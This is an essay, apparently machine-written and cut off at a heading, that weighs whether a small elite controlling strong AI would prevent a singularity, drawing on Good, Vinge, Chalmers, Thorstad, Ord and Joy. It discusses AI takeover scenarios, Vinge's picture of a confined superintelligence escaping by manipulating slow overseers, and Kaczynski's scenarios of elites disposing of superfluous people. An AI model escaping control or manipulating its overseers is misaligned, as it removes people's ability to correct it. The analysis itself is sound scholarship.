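# Would strong AI bring about a technological singularity, and would control by a small elite prevent it?

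## What a technological singularity is, and what the elite objection claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control and changes human civilisation in ways that nobody can predict. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. Machines become good enough to do the work of AI researchers and design better machines, which then design better ones still. People disagree about whether and when this will happen, and even about whether it has started. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year.

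One reason to doubt that strong AI would bring about a singularity is the elite-control objection. It claims that a singularity is unlikely because a small group of people will command the most powerful AI systems, keep control of them, and stop them from taking over the world. The objection rests partly on facts about companies, governments and software, but it also depends a good deal on how "singularity" is defined. Some definitions exclude anything a ruling group controls, while under others it makes no difference who is in charge.

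### Acceleration, control and surprise

The definition above has three elements: growth speeds up, humans lose control of it, and the results are unpredictable. Any of them can occur alone. An industry can grow faster every year while people still control it. A computer worm that nobody can recall is out of control even if its spread is not accelerating, and many inventions have surprised makers who kept control of them. An older wording, still widely used, requires growth to become irreversible as well as uncontrollable. If a ruling group lost control for a month and then regained it, the episode would arguably fit only the newer wording.

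In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) breaks any singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents. If it doubled every two years, its growth would be exponential, and it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. Growth can also be hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Physical limits would stop any real process short of that. A group trying to stay in command would have two decades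 to notice and respond in the exponential example, but only about a year and a half in Bostrom's model.

*Strong AI* here means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. (The philosopher John Searle used the phrase for a program that literally has a mind.) *Superintelligence* is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) suggests a benchmark for it, a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system that produces apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has a mind in Searle's sense.

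An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, squeezing years of progress into months or less, and it would lead from strong AI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in 1965. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops: one that needs only software improvements, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs faster chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. This difference also matters for control, because a government can monitor a construction site more easily than a training run.

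### Vinge, Kurzweil and Good

The technological sense of "singularity" comes from a conversation, reported by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, in which John von Neumann said technology was approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term in the 1980s and gave it a narrower meaning. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses it to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, through AI or another route such as linking people closely to computers. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

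Vinge stressed that nobody can see past the event, which is why it is called a singularity. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) traces the name to physics, where predictions fail at a singularity, and adds that such singularities also crush whatever enters them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the same word for an event he predicts will arrive in 2045. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, computing power follows a smooth curve and people gradually merge with their machines through implants. Good's explosion need not follow a smooth curve or involve merging with machines.

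Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that these three schools are compatible only in their modest forms. One can believe at once that advances in technology speed up further advances, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that smarter designers would build still smarter designers. The bolder versions contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under Vinge's strong claim, and is also assuming that those minds will not speed up the trend, which contradicts Good's.

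Chalmers instead sorts uses of the term by strength. In the loosest sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence go to infinity. For example, if AI designers take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place. Chalmers prefers a middle sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite, and he kept to it in a later reply to his critics. Unlike any of these, Thorstad's definition includes control, because the growth continues until artificial agents far more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny.

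Two people can agree about what is happening and still disagree about whether it is a singularity. In a forum discussion titled *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, the original poster judged that a slow singularity was already under way, though its full effects would take until the end of the century. One commenter replied that there was no singularity yet. Another asked why a leap in intelligence that took hours instead of seconds shouldn't count as an explosion. The disagreement was partly about evidence and partly about what counts as a singularity, which evidence could not have settled.

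### The objection as an argument

No published work seems to set out the elite-control objection in full. People usually raise it in informal discussion, in a sentence or two. Its proponents use "bots" to mean AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human guidance. Commanding them means deciding what they are trained for, told to do and allowed to access.

1. A small number of people will command the powerful bots.
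2. Those people can keep command.
3. They will have reason to prevent runaway growth, or to prevent AI from displacing people.
4. A singularity requires that humans lose control or that AI displaces people.

If all four claims are true, a singularity is unlikely. Three are forecasts, and the last is about what "singularity" means. That last claim is false in Chalmers's preferred sense, in which an intelligence explosion controlled by a small group is still a singularity. Someone who uses the word his way can defend the objection only by relying on the forecast that the elite will prevent runaway growth. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", and his examples of defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. He adds that nothing internal to AI can exclude them. On this reading, the objection is a prediction that one of these defeaters will occur,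 so it does not refute the argument for a singularity.

Several published arguments resemble the objection, but most support the opposite conclusion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts from much the same premise, that AI is more likely to let a small group gain power over everyone else than to lead to a contest between AI and humanity. But the book treats this as a danger. It suggests that the rich and powerful will be tempted to have their own minds occupy the largest artificial brains, which would give them a reason to start an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

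*Godseed* (2014) contains a different objection about small groups. It argues that a small group could not cause a singularity, because a singularity concerns the whole globe and funding such rapid technological change would take at least a very large nation. The elite-control objection instead claims that a small group would be powerful enough to prevent one.

The philosophy forum thread *AI and Existential Risk* argues that a small elite could keep control of strong AI. Intelligence gives people opportunities, but their power comes from allies and employees, and an AI will not have those social connections. This argument has some merit, but it holds only as long as operators keep their AIs away from money and staff, since an AI that runs a department has employees. The engineer Eric Drexler made a more technical argument that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical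 barriers and then examine their results safely.

Vinge thought Drexler's confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely get out by offering "helpful advice". At that ratio, overseers who met once a week would meet about once every 19,000 years for the machine. The ratio is only illustrative, and a machine that has to wait for laboratory results or new chips would lose much of its advantage. Vinge also made an argument that does not depend on speed. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition between people would favour the rival.

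The same competition weakens the premise about motives. Vinge held that even if every government feared the singularity, progress towards it would continue, because a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) similarly argues that even a foolproof method of controlling AI would need worldwide enforcement, against the military incentives of nations and the commercial incentives of firms. Even if each group in command would like to hold back, the objection therefore works only if all of them do so or one can stop the rest.

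Bostrom calls that last arrangement a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy. A treaty or a conquest might create one. For AI to create one, a small group would have to pull far ahead of everybody else, and *How far can AI jump* argues that AI could give a group such a lead only through a jump in progress bigger than any that human invention has produced so far. Elite control would then depend on something very like the explosive growth it is supposed to prevent. Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a takeover without a sudden step is possible but less likely. It is therefore harder, though not impossible, to maintain both that the few would be all-powerful and that AI progress would be unremarkable.

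### Whose control?

The elite objection is quite different depending on whether "beyond human control" means beyond the control of any human or beyond the control of people in general.

If "human control" means control by any human, technology is under human control even when only five people can still correct the machines and switch them off. Under the common definition, there is then no singularity. The objection doesn't need the premise that the few will have good motives, because keeping command is enough. But it succeeds mostly because of how the word is defined. The five could let AI research double repeatedly, build a superintelligence and overturn the world's economy within a year, and this still wouldn't count as a singularity. That would do little to reassure anyone who worried about a singularity because of its effects on ordinary life.

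If the phrase refers to people at large, then for almost everybody, growth that a small elite directs is in practice as much beyond their control as growth that nobody directs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how small groups might use AI persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons to "lock-in" their control over society, perhaps permanently. On this reading, elite control does not prevent the loss of human control and may be the form that loss takes.

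But not every concentration of power is a singularity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that AI can shift power between people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend, but argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. A claim of permanent disempowerment must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. If courts, voters or rival institutions can still overrule the people at the top, the public has kept some indirect control.

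Because of this ambiguity, it is useful to reserve "loss of control" for a state in which no human group can correct or stop an AI system that acts against the group's wishes. Even under this narrower definition, some cases are unclear. In the kindest future Vinge could picture, humans who declined to be enhanced might receive "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Similarly, a committee that approves whatever its AI systems recommend, because no member can check the reasoning, has the authority to refuse but no real basis for doing so. The elite objection assumes that such a committee is in command, which is debatable.

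### Displaced from what?

"Displacement" is also unclear, because AI might displace people from their jobs, from decision-making, or from their place as the dominant beings on Earth. An article in UnHerd groups three worries together, that machines will take people's jobs, that a "tiny elite" will hold power (a fear it credits to the computer scientist Bill Joy), and that machines will take over altogether.

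Jobs can disappear without a singularity. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2017), who was sceptical about the singularity, still expected AI to deskill and displace many professionals. Vinge did see a connection, but he counted unemployment among the symptoms that a singularity was approaching, as truly productive work became the preserve of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". It is also not obvious why the people in command would want to prevent this displacement, since owners usually gain by replacing salaried workers with software.

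The objection is most persuasive when humanity's existence is at stake. If superintelligent machines drove out or killed humanity, the elite would go too, so they have as strong a self-interested reason as anyone to prevent it. Most people would also accept displacement on that scale as a singularity, so in this case, unlike others, the premise about the elite's motives and the premise about what "singularity" means concern the same event. The remaining doubt is whether the elite would see the danger in time and could act on it together.

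*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) considers a gradual takeover more plausible than the sudden rise of a single machine. In the gradual case, AI systems come to run important parts of the economy, and people do not quite realise they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on the systems and taking decisions back is difficult or impossible. An elite might welcome the early stages, since it would no longer have to share the decisions it hands to bots with a ministry or a workforce. The people with the most bots are the most likely to delegate in this way, and they could gradually lose control without ever choosing to give it up.

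## Bill Joy's essay of 2000: rule by machines or by a tiny elite

In April 2000, Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The essay brought a wide audience the idea that people could gradually lose control of their machines without ever choosing to. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. People in his field paid attention, and Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in a reply that July that the essay was getting "a lot of buzz".

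Near the start, Joy quotes a passage that describes two possible futures. In one, machines make all the decisions. In the other, a "tiny elite" of humans keeps control and no longer needs anyone else. The second is one of the best-known versions of the elite-control objection's first premise, that a small number of people will command the powerful bots.

### Where the passage came from

Joy came across the passage through Ray Kurzweil. The two met in a hotel bar at a conference in autumn 1998, where Kurzweil was arguing with John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. The book included a long quotation headed "The New Luddite Challenge". Readers learned only when they turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski,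 the Unabomber.

Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One of them gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. The passage comes from the manifesto that The New York Times and The Washington Post published jointly in 1995, under duress, hoping to end the attacks. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and felt he could easily have been the next target. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and thought that calling its author a Luddite did not answer it. Kaczynski's crimes are not evidence for or against the argument, and taking it seriously does not excuse them.

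### Dependence without a takeover

Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that can do everything better than people, and that vast systems of these machines do all the work. This scenario extends strong AI to physical work. He then asks who makes the decisions.

If the machines do, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity is at their mercy. The obvious reply is that people would never be foolish enough to hand over that much power. Kaczynski does not expect them to do it deliberately, and he does not expect the machines to seize power either. He expects a drift:

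1. Society becomes more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually, keeping the system running takes decisions so complex that people cannot make them intelligently.
4. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

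Each handover in this story can be sensible on its own, and the machines need no intentions, hostile or otherwise. The argument is weakest between the second and third steps, where Kaczynski assumes that people who delegate a task lose the ability to do it. They could keep that ability through practice. An electricity company, for example, could regularly rehearse running its grid without its software. But the rehearsals would cost money every year and look wasteful as long as the software worked, so a company with cheaper rivals might well give them up.

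In the last step, people also lose control of the machines for practical purposes, though in an unusual way. They could still switch the machines off, but nobody could survive doing so, and no sane group would do it even if the machines acted against everyone's wishes.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers, and asked him about Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, and he seemed at peace with this. But gradual change is not reassuring by itself, because getting used to each change is also how people would slide into the dependence that Kaczynski describes.

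### The tiny elite

If humans keep control instead, Kaczynski allows that an ordinary person might still control a car or a personal computer, but he expects a tiny elite to control the large systems. He thinks this is already the case, but predicts that better techniques will give the elite more control over the masses, and that the masses will be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system" because nobody will need human work any more.

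The outcome depends on the elite's character. A ruthless elite may exterminate everyone else. A more humane one may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after people, meeting their physical needs, giving them wholesome hobbies and providing "treatment" for anyone who is dissatisfied. Kaczynski thinks people in this last society might be happy, but would have the status of domestic animals.

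Kaczynski's point about superfluous people is stronger than his predictions about what an elite would do to them. Rulers have always needed farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could sometimes win concessions by refusing to cooperate. If machines do all the work, a general strike would not hurt the rulers. Most people would then depend on the elite's goodwill. The elite would not necessarily want to get rid of them, since people look after children and the very old without needing their labour. Kaczynski also claims too readily that an elite controls the large systems today. Courts and elections limit what their owners can do, and he does not explain how these limits would disappear.

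Kaczynski's elite has very different motives from the one in the elite-control objection. Its members use AI to take away everyone else's work and their say in decisions, and in the two worst versions they eliminate everyone else.

### What Joy concluded

The phrase about a tiny elite is Kaczynski's, although UnHerd credits Joy with the warning. Joy's own main fear was closer to the opposite, that dangerous power would spread too widely. For a time at least, building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, putting accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He had in mind terrorists and careless laboratories, which could do enormous harm without ruling anyone.

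He also feared robots and microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, writing that "a bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many." He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. Joy read Kaczynski's scenario as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics that produced resistant bacteria. Complex systems react to changes in ways their designers do not foresee, and a career spent trying to make software reliable had convinced him that people overestimate their ability to design things.

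Joy rejected the idea of building defences against each technology because he thought the defences would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that this would be hard to enforce, because companies were doing most of the work, military and commercial uses were difficult to separate, and inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Joy believed that people could stop, but only through a deliberate decision backed by verification on an unprecedented scale. He did not expect the people already in charge of the technology to do this as a matter of course.

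### Machine owners and prophets

Later writers still discussed control by a tiny elite but mostly left out extermination. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Max Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the physicist Stephen Hawking's answers to questions from the public on Reddit in October 2015. Asked about mass unemployment, Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome depends on how the wealth is distributed. Everyone can live in "luxurious leisure" if it is shared, but most people can end up miserably poor if the machine owners lobby successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards poverty for most.

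Hawking's good outcome resembles the life that Kaczynski's soft-hearted liberals provide, in that machines do the work and everyone has enough. Kaczynski regards this life as captivity, partly because he thought people need to strive for things. The difference is also political, because people who have voted themselves a share of the wealth can vote again if they dislike the result, while people living on an elite's generosity cannot.

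A 2017 column titled "How the robot apocalypse will actually go down" argues that ownership is the central issue because robots serve their owners. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm algorithms can do, probably wrote it. She began writing for the opinion site Bloomberg View that January, as mathbabe's *Bloomberg View!* (2017) announced on her blog, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the column is hers. An earlier post on the blog, mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google what are their plans* (2013), treated the question of whether the singularity would ever happen as irrelevant and asked what follows when people who believe in it also control a powerful company.

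In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence work as "a strategy for power". In his account, technology executives describe superintelligence as both dangerous and inevitable, and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Investors then supply money, researchers follow it, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research get fewer resources. The future comes to resemble the prediction because the prediction attracted resources, whether or not it was originally accurate. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks.

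O'Sullivan is persuasive about who benefits from talk of inevitability, but a company can profit from a prediction that turns out to be correct, so this does not show whether the talk is false. He also points out that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but the capabilities of current systems are better evidence about the current forecast than the failure of earlier ones.

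### Futures the fork leaves out

Kaczynski presents machine rule and elite rule as the only two possibilities once machines outperform people. He omits the possibility that many people might share control of the large systems. O'Sullivan suggests public or cooperative ownership of major computing resources, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition. He also describes unions that have begun building data trusts, which let workers govern how others use information about them. These projects are tiny compared with the leading AI companies and do not show that shared control is likely, but they are evidence that Kaczynski needed an argument for ruling it out.

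Shared control would make the objection's first premise false, but it would not necessarily be safe. Joy worried that giving everyone the most capable machines might give them new weapons. Sharing the wealth that machines produce, as Hawking wanted, does not carry that risk. A society could share the wealth by taxing the machines' owners heavily, for example, while still restricting who operates the machines.

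Kaczynski also treats the two futures as final, when elite rule could lead to machine rule. His account of drift doesn't depend on how many people are delegating, so an elite that left more and more decisions to its machines could become dependent on them too. Returning to elite rule would be much harder, because switching the machines off would be as suicidal for the elite as for everyone else. To stay in control, the elite might have to keep some decisions for itself and accept worse results.

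The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, imagined a similar sequence with governments in place of an elite. In a completely free market, he argued, robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what humans could afford. Governments could prevent this by taxing the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. They could also pass laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice". Moravec still expected robots to succeed humanity in the end. On his account, then, initial human control need not last.

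### From command to a halt

None of these writers argues that progress would stop because a few people were in control. Kaczynski could not have argued this, since his elite appears only after machines have surpassed people at everything. In the same session in which he discussed machine owners, Hawking said that AI able to improve itself without human help might cause an intelligence explosion, resulting in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Even if robots obey their owners, that doesn't limit how capable they become. O'Sullivan doubts that superintelligence is inevitable, but he thinks the people in control are speeding up the race, with each company citing less careful rivals as its reason to hurry. The elite-control objection also assumes that an elite in control of AI would hold back its development, which needs separate evidence.

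Joy's essay contains mixed historical evidence on whether a small group would hold back a dangerous technology. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists who built the first atomic bomb, largely out of fear that Hitler would get one. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists felt the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and Joy thinks the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was so close. The United States was still at war with Japan, so this was a poor moment for restraint. Still, the small group in control kept building the bomb after its original reason for doing so was gone.

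The United States later gave up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy wrote that it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so they could end up with rogue states or terrorists. By the same reasoning, an AI elite would have a motive to stop developing its most powerful bots if it expected others to copy them easily. But if others could copy the bots, the elite could not count on remaining the only people who commanded them.

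## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine: the argument for an intelligence explosion

Many warnings about self-improving AI, including Stephen Hawking's comparison of people with snails, go back to a few lines that I. J. Good published in 1965. Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. To prevent a singularity, an elite would have to interrupt the process of self-improvement that Good described.

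### Good's argument and his proviso

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then takes four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
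4. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

Good wrote that the last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage almost always drop this condition. They also ignore the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Chalmers also drops the condition when he quotes the passage.

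The condition matters for the elite-control objection because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work it out for themselves. A small group in command would need the same honest advice as anyone else, from the machine it was trying to control. The opening sentence also suggests that a person can see the need for control and still want to build the machine as soon as possible.

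The third step is the weakest. Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not that its successors keep improving by worthwhile amounts. The first machine might design a slightly better one that cannot make the next improvement.

### From AI to AI++

In 2010, Chalmers filled in the missing steps of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something prevents any given step. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him.

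For the step to AI, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. He calls a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

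The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

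If the thesis fails, the series can stall quickly. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The compounded gain is only about 21%, however many generations follow. He doubts that returns would fall like this, because small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, yet he helped to design the computer, while most people have designed nothing of importance.

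### Choosing not to continue

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would stop intelligence from amplifying itself, for example because returns diminish or humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to abilities that matter less to us. For instance, programming ability might soar without much improvement in the ability to wage war or make peace. Manifestation obstacles would keep a system from using its ability to create a more intelligent successor. These defeaters can be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as disinclination or active prevention.

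Under the elite-control objection, the defeater would be motivational, because the people able to continue improving AI would choose not to and would stop anyone else who tried. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, which supports the objection, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

He also reports a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because, as Vinge argued, a foreign power might then create it first. One discussion at one academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, though the participants were trained to think about rivals.

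A motivational defeater, such as a decision to stop, works only as long as people stand by it, whereas a law of physics limits everyone permanently and needs no enforcement. Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but he describes one way it might. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating greater successors could start an explosion if it came first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to block it. An elite could use such systems as police, but it would first have to build machines more intelligent than any human and then stop there.

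### When progress speeds up

Whether there would be an explosion to prevent depends on how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances. Economists have a simple way to express this. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given computer, and let C be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. Suppose that

S = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Doubling the effort therefore makes the software four times as efficient if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

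As long as humans do the research, better software doesn't by itself produce more researchers. But if research is fully automated, the researchers are programs, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research effort per unit of time is then proportional to S.

Each doubling of S then starts with twice the workforce of the previous one but needs 2^(1/r) times as much work. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. This ratio is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1, so progress speeds up.

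Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At r = 1.5, the next one needs about 1.59 times as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes about 9.5 months. At r = 0.7, it needs about 2.7 times as much work, so it takes about 16 months even with twice as many researchers.

| Returns to research effort | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to become 16 times as efficient |
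|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6 | about 35 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 | about 79 months |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls acceleration "foom" and deceleration "fizzle", terms taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. "Fizzle" is a little misleading, because even at r = 0.7, software becomes sixteen times as efficient in under seven years. That could change a great deal while leaving a government time to respond.

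### Why the series never reaches its end

At r = 1.5, each doubling time in the table is about a fifth shorter than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 58 months. Taken literally, the formula predicts infinitely efficient software in under five years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once. In reality, it takes time to design the next system, build it and put it to work. Ord calls this the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into five years. Each generation's improvement may be large, but it is finite, so the total is finite too.

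Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving each time, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster designers, is fast enough. Generations lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity by any fixed date. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a model good at research. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process would take decades.

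The process would also have limits. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible design, and some knowledge isn't in the training data. Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would start at a steady, human-driven rate and accelerate as AI took over the research. It would settle at a much faster steady rate once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off.

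An explosion in Chalmers's preferred sense remains possible, since capabilities might rise many times over before levelling off, but a date for the singularity cannot be read off a curve. Ord also shows that, without the simple formula, returns measured over a limited period cannot establish whether growth is heading for infinity. Growth in an ability of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it would not show that the curve was going to become vertical. An elite relying on its own measurements would have the same difficulty. Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

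### Ideas get harder to find

Most objections to Good's argument are versions of the claim that research gets harder faster than researchers get better. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves put forward one version in 2011, which they called the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay human-level AI, because they thought it would require a deep understanding of human cognition. Engineers have since built very capable systems without that understanding, by training large networks on data. But the brake may still apply to AI research itself, which is a reason to expect a low r.

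Thorstad makes the fullest case against the singularity hypothesis, arguing that it relies on implausible growth assumptions. A forum post, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, gives his evidence. In the 1950s, every inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern, and because self-improvement takes many cycles, even a small decline in productivity per cycle would compound.

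These figures show that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion doesn't require research to stay equally hard. One reader commented on the summary that in some coherent models, AI research output grows faster than the difficulty does. In the worked example, each doubling at r = 1.5 needs 59% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce has doubled. Drug research lacked this feedback, since finding a better drug did not double the number of chemists. Thorstad's evidence therefore leaves the value of r for AI research open.

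He also argues that machine intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Over fifty years, the number of transistors on a circuit rose about 33-million-fold, or roughly 25 doublings, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

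But a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Thorstad's contrast can therefore depend on the choice of scale. He can still ask which scale matters, and why a higher score on it should give a machine the power to transform the world. One answer is to measure how many researchers' worth of work the machines can do, rather than how intelligent they are. On that measure, a doubling of efficiency has an obvious practical meaning, even if no single machine becomes cleverer.

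Thorstad is more convincing about Turing. Turing's success is a single data point from the early days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Some of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer, in which case his example is evidence about design ability, not intelligence in general.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised a related doubt in a 2017 article. Being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, so a more intelligent machine may not be much better at making itself more intelligent. Walsh also argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks much faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good answer to people who expect faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. It is weaker against the loop in the worked example, which starts with programs that can already do AI research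 and adds more of them.

Specialists were divided when Walsh wrote. In a study released in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They asked about the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the language models that write much of the code at AI companies.

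### The time that experiments take

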